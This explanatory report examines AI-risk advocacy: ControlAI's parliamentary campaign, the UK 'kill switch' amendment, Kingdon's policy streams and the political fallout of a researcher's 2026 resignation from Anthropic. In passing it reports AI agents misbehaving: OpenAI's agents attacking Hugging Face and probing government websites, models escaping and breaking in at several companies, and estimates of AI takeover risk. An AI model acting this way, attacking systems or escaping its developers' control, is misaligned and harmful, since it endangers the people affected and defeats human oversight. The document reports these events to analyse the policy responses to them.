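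He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Staff introduced him to two members of Congress. About one office in ten was considering introducing an AI bill or taking a leading role in someone else's. He counted roughly four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding those few people and getting to know them.

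Many staff asked Wasil for draft legislation, preferably something short that already looked like a bill. He had ideas for a licensing system, but they were in a paper of more than twenty pages, and he later wished he had brought a draft bill and a one-page summary. Dana got the same request and had no answer.

A commenter who went to Washington in 2018 to work on AI noticed that Wasil's account never mentioned committees, where lawmakers settle the text of most bills. The commenter argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees matter. He said that a chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it, and that a bill also needs a committee member who will keep pressing for it. This fits his view that a handful of contacts mattered more than all the other meetings.

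Wasil introduced several of these contacts to Thomas Larsen, who was starting an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. Wasil later helped the group draft legislation, but Congress did not pass it, and the group failed to get the funding it needed. Congressional staff change jobs often, so contacts like Wasil's soon lose their value unless somebody maintains them.

Those offices would have heard about the dangers of AI that summer even without Wasil, because Altman testified to the Senate in May and the extinction statement appeared two weeks later. Wasil's contribution was probably the introductions. He also had an advantage that Dana lacks, because his email named the organisation that issued the extinction statement.

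### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has used cold outreach on a larger scale. In September 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to sign a short statement. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one of the group's advisers had given 140 first briefings by February 2026, usually with a colleague present. In 126 of them she met the parliamentarian in person, whereas Wasil had mostly met junior staff. British politicians' offices often have only two to five people, so fewer staff are available to meet visitors in their place.

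In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes first looking for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She recommends writing repeatedly to people who don't reply, and ending each meeting by asking who else might be interested. She found that more than 80% of the parliamentarians knew AI only from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One assured her that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

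The MPs and staff who first saw the statement told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, but the statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a politician could sign it without claiming to know whether AI might kill everyone. In meetings, she likewise showed people the list of names before making any argument, because she knew her own word carried little weight.

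The statement's signatories also agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

García Martínez recalls that the first few supporters were the hardest to win. She says numbers then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that, because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. The published totals fit part of this account. In May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed had signed, or roughly two dozen. The total passed 100 by December, growing by about eleven a month, but growth then slowed to about five a month, and the total reached 125 in May 2026. Perhaps the most receptive parliamentarians had already signed, or the staff were busy with other work.

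In an evaluation of ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and a co-author report that about 48.5% of the politicians who met with ControlAI and did not already support the campaign signed after the meeting. The figure excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. It also excludes politicians who ignored ControlAI's messages, who were probably harder to persuade than those who agreed to meet.

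Meetings produced far more signatures than emails from the public. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. However, some emails may have made a meeting easier to get.

ControlAI has also used the method abroad. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. This comes closer than anything in Britain to one person getting a legislature to act, although an organisation paid him and lent him its name. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but the evaluators counted only 18 members among them.

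Besides signing, the British supporters have raised the issue in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked for the debate, opened it by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His thanks are better evidence of influence than the campaign's own reports, and the Lords might well not have held the debate without ControlAI.

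Ministers were less responsive. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a speaker in the debate complaining that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft. In May an MP asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how he would replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. He began with the existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's planned laws, included a bill on "regulating for growth" that would let businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

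### The "kill switch" amendment

ControlAI also helped write a clause for a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed it on March 18, 2026, with backing from eleven MPs in three parties. It was officially new clause 12 (NC12), but Computer Weekly and others called it a "kill switch".

NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this threatened a catastrophe such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse for one. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and regulations would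 have let operators challenge some of the measures in the High Court. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Sobel had given Parliament wording it could use, but it seems to have had a gap. The wording covered AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it apparently would not have covered a model that a company was still testing internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face that July.

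UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) still listed NC12 as "No decision" on June 3. NC12 was among dozens of amendments scheduled for debate on June 16, when Sobel spoke. According to Valerie Vaz MP's page on the bill, MPs voted on three amendments that day, none of them NC12, so it almost certainly failed without a vote.

A vote would probably not have saved it, since MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on. One of these, on sharing data with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial, lost by 246 votes to 162 (Beyond the Vote, 2026), even though both Sobel and Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, supported it. The government had also said in February that it wanted the bill to be "technology-agnostic rather than focused on particular areas of risk" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). The bill then went to the Lords, where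 Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's main definitions covered chatbots (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

NC12 may still have had some effect. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Sobel had asked for something similar three months earlier. But the attack on Hugging Face came between the debate and the report, and could have led ministers to the same idea without him.

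Unlike a minister's goodwill, parliamentarians' signatures can survive a change of government. Andy Burnham has formed a new cabinet since the June debate, and *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in PoliticsHome, has already urged him to act. The parliamentarians who signed under his predecessor can press him too.

### How impressive are 125 signatures?

lgonza and the co-author call the campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed this and asked readers for criticism. Their figures for ControlAI come largely from ControlAI itself, and they count from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. An earlier start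 would mean that the 125 signatures took about twenty months instead of sixteen.

Some of the eight campaigns compared with ControlAI's collected different kinds of support. Greenpeace gathered pledges from voters, for example, and a Palestinian solidarity campaign signed up local councillors. Three of the others are closer matches because they asked MPs to support a particular demand. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs.

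| Campaign | Demand | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A climate law | 412 | about 42 | 9.8 |

Measured this way, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The evaluators can fairly reply that the others had a head start. MPs already knew about climate change, and 61% of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI also had only about three people working on the British Parliament, while Friends of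 the Earth had ten to twenty. Its results are impressive for a small team working on an unfamiliar subject, but it didn't recruit MPs unusually quickly.

The evaluators also rate signing ControlAI's statement as a high commitment, comparable to backing a specific law, which seems too generous. The statement names no bill, and its signatories ask the government to keep a promise that Labour had made, so a Labour MP could sign without rebelling. It also doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but the other signatures aren't evidence of support for one.

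The Big Ask climate campaign got much further than ControlAI has. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. By then, about 200,000 people had written to their MPs and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign. ControlAI had been working for about eighteen months when the government announced a bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, but it was a different kind of bill from the one ControlAI's supporters wanted.

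Ministers decide what goes into a King's Speech. Official records show that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

The evaluators point out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and it did brief the prime minister's office. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. But a British government with a comfortable majority can ignore 46 MPs, especially when many of them belong to its own party and are not threatening to vote against it.

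### Two experiments on access and votes

Neither Wasil nor ControlAI can show what the same politicians would have done without a meeting. Two American field experiments addressed that problem by randomizing how, or whether, each politician was approached.

In a 2016 study, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that was emailing 191 congressional offices to ask for meetings about a bill. The people who wanted to attend had all donated to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that these people were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. A member of Congress or chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5% of the offices that were told about the donations and 2.4% of the others. When Kalla and Broockman also counted meetings with other senior staff, people described as donors were still three to four times as likely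 to meet someone senior.

The percentages come from only a handful of meetings, with one group asking about one bill. The experiment also measured only who came to a meeting, and a politician who meets a donor may still vote against what the donor wants. But the experiment helps explain why Wasil, who offered neither money nor local votes, mostly met junior staff. Companies can offer much more than the donors in the experiment did. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million to spend on the 2026 American elections.

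Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether telling legislators what their constituents think could change how they vote. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session whose agenda included a one-off tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the rebate and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts. They reported in 2011 that members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The difference came mainly from districts where the rebate was less popular than members might have assumed.

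The experiment covered a single vote in a small legislature, on a subject few members had strong views about. British MPs usually vote with their party, and a member who has already taken a public position on AI would probably be harder to move. Still, the experiment suggests that lawmakers respond to facts about their own voters that they can't easily get elsewhere. ControlAI showed MPs a national poll in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. Figures for each MP's own constituency might have been more persuasive. Dana is a statistician and could produce such estimates from survey data. State legislators might be more receptive to those than to another essay about near misses.

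### Too few advocates, or too few proposals?

People who want stronger rules for AI disagree about whether their field mainly lacks advocates or worked-out policies. Charbel, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in 2026 that the field has plenty of ideas but too few people presenting them to politicians. He cites an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer at least as many advocates as researchers. The estimate is based on job titles and public staff lists, so it may undercount researchers who also brief officials.

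His main evidence is that companies have not adopted measures they already know about. SaferAI, the French nonprofit that criticised the early safety frameworks, gave Anthropic the highest score for managing risk, at only 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already used by any company in the industry would score 59%. Companies could close that gap without more research, though even a score of 59% would leave much undone.

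Charbel also thinks that politicians need to hear an argument several times. He points to another study by Broockman and Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. If a single conversation does so little, it is surprising that nearly half of the politicians ControlAI met agreed to sign. Perhaps many of them were already worried about AI, or agreeing to sign was easier than changing their minds.

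García Martínez largely agrees with Charbel. She writes that parliamentarians have little time to look for technical papers, and that many were surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive people. She and Charbel work for organisations that would benefit if donors moved money from research to advocacy, as Charbel acknowledges.

Others think advocates have had too little to ask for. In the discussion of Wasil's meetings, one participant described someone who was gaining influence in the US government but left to do research because people in AI governance had no specific requests for the government. Wasil thought the field did too much research and too little outreach, but he conceded that most published proposals had not become much more concrete. A list of proposals might include "licensing" without specifying the rules of a licensing system.

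Advocacy without good proposals can also do harm. Charbel discusses Dean Ball's fear that hasty laws will lock in the wrong approach, and the researcher Richard Ngo's warning that people alarmed about AI may respond by founding another AI company. Altman and Musk did much the same in 2015. Charbel replies to Ngo that advocates now have specific requests to make. His disagreement with Ball is mostly about the size of the danger. People will risk a flawed law if they think AI is about as likely as not to seize control from humanity, but not if they think this is very unlikely.

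A reader of Charbel's post worried that today's safety tests might not work on future models that keep learning after release, so a law built around those tests could target the wrong systems. Charbel answered that compulsory tests and incident reports would show governments when the methods had stopped working. That is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents, but a weaker one for writing a particular test into law.

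Charbel had also quoted an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, that enough political will for a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt commented that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, though much would depend on how well governments carried out the agreement. Charbel replied that he would replace the 7% with Greenblatt's current figure of about 19%. These figures are one person's rough guesses, but the need to carry out the agreement well strengthens the case for the researchers, since somebody has to work out how to do it.

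Lawmakers wanted something they could act on. Congressional staff asked Wasil for a draft bill, and a British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. Answering such requests takes someone who can turn research into legislative text and explain it to the politician who has to defend it. Even that may not be enough if the government is unwilling, since NC12 had a finished text, a sponsor in Parliament and an organised campaign.

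## What did one researcher's resignation change in September 2026, and why then?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two days later the thread had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. By early December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

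### Kingdon's three streams

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon held 247 interviews about health and transport policy, asking people in and around the US government why they worked on some subjects and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that officials seldom identify a problem, compare the possible solutions and pick the best. He described problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams that each develop at their own pace.

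Kingdon says a condition becomes a problem when officials come to believe they should do something about it. Commuters can put up with a decaying bridge for decades, for example, until it collapses. Proposals come from specialists, such as congressional staff, academics and lobbyists, who often work on an idea for years before any politician wants it. Politics covers elections, the public mood, organised pressure and changes of personnel.

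A policy window opens when a disaster or an election makes officials receptive, and it may close within weeks. Before it closes, somebody has to connect a finished proposal to the problem. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs" because they invest time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted, and he compared them to surfers waiting for a wave. He also found that presidents, members of Congress and journalists mostly decide which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists write the options.

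A weakness of the model is that once a law has passed, anyone can look back, find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and say that they came together. The model is more useful for a case like Coxon's, in which some things changed and others didn't, because we can ask which stream was missing for the things that didn't change.

### Seven weeks before the resignation

| Date in 2026 | Event |
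|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face earlier that month |
| July 23 | Representative Ted Lieu introduces the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 26 | Outside investigators publish their report on the attack |
| September 3 | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a ban on superintelligence |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
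| September 12 | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| September 19 | President Trump promises not to hinder the AI industry |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar publish the text of their bill |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

Officials had a problem to deal with well before Coxon resigned. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced his bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the attack in his press release, according to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Two days is little time to write a bill, so Lieu probably had much of it ready and was waiting for an occasion, as Kingdon would expect.

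The July 28 letter came from inside the industry, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Stanford Review counts 1,300 signatories and describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports more cautious wording, saying that industry and government might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

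The proposed superintelligence ban was also public five days before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation can't have caused it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says that Sanders introduced the bill on September 3, but about a week later he was still promising to introduce it "soon". The Associated Press reported on the bill on September 23, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors had evidently announced the plan and published a summary on September 3, then finished the text later. Sanders's office justified the ban by citing the escapes and break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

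The resignation could have affected the bill's final wording, because the sponsors changed some of it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The text they later released described AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, which is a harder standard to meet. Casar also stressed that the bill would halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Coxon had warned most about self-improving AI. But that worry was already familiar, and ordinary redrafting could explain both changes.

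### Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. His job was to make the models more capable, rather than to work on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises his argument as a complaint about competition: researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not claim that the companies' safety work was fake.

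Reports disagree about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that he was at OpenAI until July 2026, which would mean he spent little more than two months at Anthropic. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) gives four months. Solender's figure is more likely right because he writes for Axios, which had interviewed Coxon. All the reports agree that Coxon spent three years in total at the two companies. Most of his first-hand knowledge was therefore about OpenAI, and a sceptic could have dismissed his view of Anthropic as a newcomer's.

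Two senior colleagues made that difficult. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also stressed that today's models pose a relatively low risk, but that qualification spread less widely than his 10% estimate. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies.

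The computer scientist Cal Newport thought these replies were the real shock. He pointed out in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former employees of AI companies had made such claims before. A company can say that a former employee misunderstood what he saw, but that answer wasn't available once its own head of alignment science had agreed with him.

### Why earlier departures had less effect

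Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't. Fame doesn't explain it, since Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, was far better known than Coxon, whose X account had no followers. Hinton made news around the world when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but that month Akash Wasil found only about one congressional office in ten considering an AI bill. Hinton had given lawmakers a reason to worry, but they had little to vote on.

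Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to products. His complaint was mainly about OpenAI's priorities, and he joined Anthropic within two weeks, so a reader could conclude that the remedy was a more careful company. Coxon had also moved to Anthropic, partly for its reputation on safety, but he then said that it wasn't acting responsibly either and left the industry.

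Another Anthropic safety researcher left early in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. This is the closest comparison because it involved the same company in the same year. The Hugging Face attack, the July letter and the announcement of several bills all came between the two resignations.

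The attack was probably the most important difference. Coxon seems to have thought so, since he wrote in his thread that warning shots like it had made agreements to slow down more viable. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence when she called on Congress to act. That month, a bipartisan group of ten House members cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

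But the four departures differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Coxon also gave a date, the end of the decade, and he resigned eight weeks before an election. Luck also affects how far a post spreads on X. If he had published the same thread in May, it would probably have brought him a few days of coverage and fewer calls from Congress.

### How Congress responded

Coxon gave lawmakers a new reason to promote their existing bills. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his Kill Switch Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

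The best evidence that he influenced a particular bill comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor on September 10. According to LaCasse (2026), they said his resignation had largely prompted Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune to work together on an AI safety bill. Thune controlled the Senate's timetable, so his involvement would have been a real change. However, International Business Times reports that Cruz had already been working on AI legislation, and people promoting a bill have a reason to connect it with the biggest story of the week. Crowell & Moring's November review of the main bills on frontier model safety didn't include this one.

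Not everyone in Congress believed him. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still favoured a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Johnson had shown no sign of planning a broad AI bill. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump called the warnings a "hoax". On September 19 he announced an "AI Force", blamed Democrats for the alarm and promised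 not to hinder the industry "in any way".

In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and several proposals, but the political conditions for a law were missing. The people who controlled the timetable and the veto did not want one, and a thread on X could not replace them before November.

Coxon was also an awkward ally for the people who did want one. Lieu cited Coxon's thread on September 9 in support of his kill-switch bill. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13, Coxon said that kill-switch laws would soon be obsolete, because a swarm of agents might already have spread across the internet when somebody reached for the switch. He said that Congress should let the companies regulate themselves for now while it worked out a long-term system, and he thought that their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports the interview.

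All of this was consistent with his thread. In it, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he had hoped for agreements between American companies and suggested that avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models. Nearly everyone in Washington noticed him, and many believed him, but he never offered legislative text, and other people supplied it.

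### How the companies responded

AI companies can act without a vote in Congress, and two of them did within the week. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman made the same promise that day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not make that promise.

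Amodei may have planned his essay before Coxon, one of his researchers, accused him of gambling with people's lives, although he published it four days afterward. He had signed a letter on the same theme, with nearly the same title, in July. Promising outsiders the same access as employees also takes some internal agreement, and Anthropic may have been discussing it for weeks. Coxon's thread could still have affected when the essay appeared and how firm its promises were. The thread may have mattered more to Altman, who would have found it harder to refuse while the resignation was leading the news.

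Without Coxon, Amodei would probably have published something similar that autumn. Altman might have taken longer to agree, or promised less. OpenAI's later decision to pause training of its most capable models on September 25 can be explained without Coxon, because the company had just disclosed that its agents had probed government websites.

On September 19, four subscribers to AI chatbots challenged the companies' promises in a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. Whatever its merits, the case shows why companies that want to slow down might also want a statute that allows them to.

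### Did he act alone?

The Stanford Review argues that Coxon's resignation was part of a planned campaign by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. The newspaper's most specific evidence is that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and that three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, even though his account was less than a week old and had never posted before. Two of the three accounts belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin. Calvin is a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group that had helped to organise the July letter.

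This is good evidence that he prepared. He must have spoken to the Journal beforehand, and he had probably told at least a few sympathetic people when to expect the thread. The early reposts could also have come from readers of the Journal's article who went looking for his account, but a tip-off seems more likely because two well-known campaigners found an account with no followers so quickly.

But timing an interview to appear with an announcement is ordinary publicity, and companies do it when they release new models. The Stanford Review does not show that anybody paid Coxon, wrote his thread or persuaded him to resign. It also does not show that Hubinger and Marks had agreed to support him, or that Amodei knew in advance. It printed no reply from Coxon, Calvin, Kokotajlo or the others it named.

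The newspaper relies mostly on personal connections to support its larger claim, that one network turned the Hugging Face attack into a campaign for a slowdown. It lists who has an account on the movement's online forum, who once worked for whom, which foundations paid for what, and who used to date whom. AI safety is a small field with a few large donors, so almost any group of people working in it would have such connections, whether or not they were coordinating. The connections also can't explain the attack itself, which OpenAI's agents carried out and OpenAI disclosed.

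If friends did help Coxon, his claims about the companies are no less likely to be true, and his colleagues confirmed part of what he said, but the help does change who gets the credit. Someone with no followers or allies would have struggled to get the Journal's interview or those first reposts, and without them the thread might never have reached Congress. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon did not expect his resignation to slow the race on its own and presented it as one more voice from inside the industry.

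### What had become law by December

The numbers people quote about Coxon mostly measure attention. His thread had about 76 million views within hours and eventually 175 million, but X counts a view each time it displays a post, whether or not anybody reads it. The Stanford Review lists 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread, about one in twenty.

In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres on the same day, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. The poll can't show how much Coxon contributed.

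His effect on the law is much harder to find. Congress had enacted none of the frontier safety bills by early December. Trump signed a law that mentions AI on December 3, but it speeds up permits for energy projects and makes new data centres plan to pay for the extra electricity they use, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The September accord with six companies is voluntary, as are the ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents that three federal agencies published in October. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that month were compulsory, but they were for documents about the security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

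On September 9, the day after Coxon's thread, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The state's legislature finishes its regular session at the end of August in election years, so lawmakers had passed both bills before Coxon resigned and were not responding to his resignation.

### The window after the election

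Lawmakers continued to discuss the subject after the thread disappeared. Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5 that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council was considering whistleblower protection and a city-run kill switch. The Senate hearing on rogue agents at which Kokotajlo testified also took place that autumn.

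In October, Anthropic sent a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its terms. Registered evaluators would examine frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could block a model only by going to court, and only if a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape was foreseeably about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53.

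Critics called this weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Calvin said it could make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the company would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Calvin won this small concession by criticising specific provisions before the bill had a sponsor. Nothing in the record shows that Coxon's thread changed any specific provision.

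The election changed the politics, but obstacles remain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join the Democrats. More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with leaders from both parties. But some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

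Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may be the best evidence that Coxon's warning had an effect. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. Trahan publicly mentioned the resignations in September, so Coxon may have helped to put the subject on her agenda. Other possible influences are *AI 2027*, the companies' own reports of how much research their models now do, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned on a similar restriction.

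The revision would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, which Dana, the statistician, has wanted all along. Senator Maria Cantwell has already published a framework that would make developers report any loss of control over their agents, and the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, also wants compulsory reporting. The next bill will probably include some kind of reporting clause whether or not Dana writes to anyone. Trahan's staff are rewriting the bill now, and they may still lack a workable definition of a near miss.

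## What makes decision-makers believe an outsider?

Suppose Dana sends Representative Trahan's staff a definition of a near miss. They have never heard of her, and they can't look inside the companies to see which incidents her definition would cover. Whether they use it therefore depends largely on whether they trust her.

### What officials say they need

Most research on how officials use evidence comes from health policy. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies from about 60 countries. The most common barrier, reported in 63 studies, was that officials couldn't easily get research. Unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings came next (54), followed by bad timing or a lack of opportunity (42). Forty-nine studies reported that collaboration helped, and 39 reported that a relationship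 with policymakers did. More than two-thirds of the studies reported that some form of contact helped.

These numbers measure how often people mention a factor, which may differ from how much it matters. Researchers asked people for their perceptions in 109 of the studies, and reported directly observing how officials used evidence in only 11. A researcher whose report had no influence may prefer to blame a lack of contacts, and an official who ignored the report has a reason to say it came too late.

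Newer reviews reach similar conclusions. *Research evidence communication for policy-makers* covers 13 studies of officials' opinions, in which the most frequent complaints were again about access and relevance. *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research from the perspective of policymakers* (Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies and finds that officials valued formal partnerships, practical advice and personal networks. But it includes only officials already taking part in research, so it can't show how a stranger like Dana gets a first reply. The reviews may also agree partly because they used similar methods, a possibility Oliver and colleagues raised about their own results.

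### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

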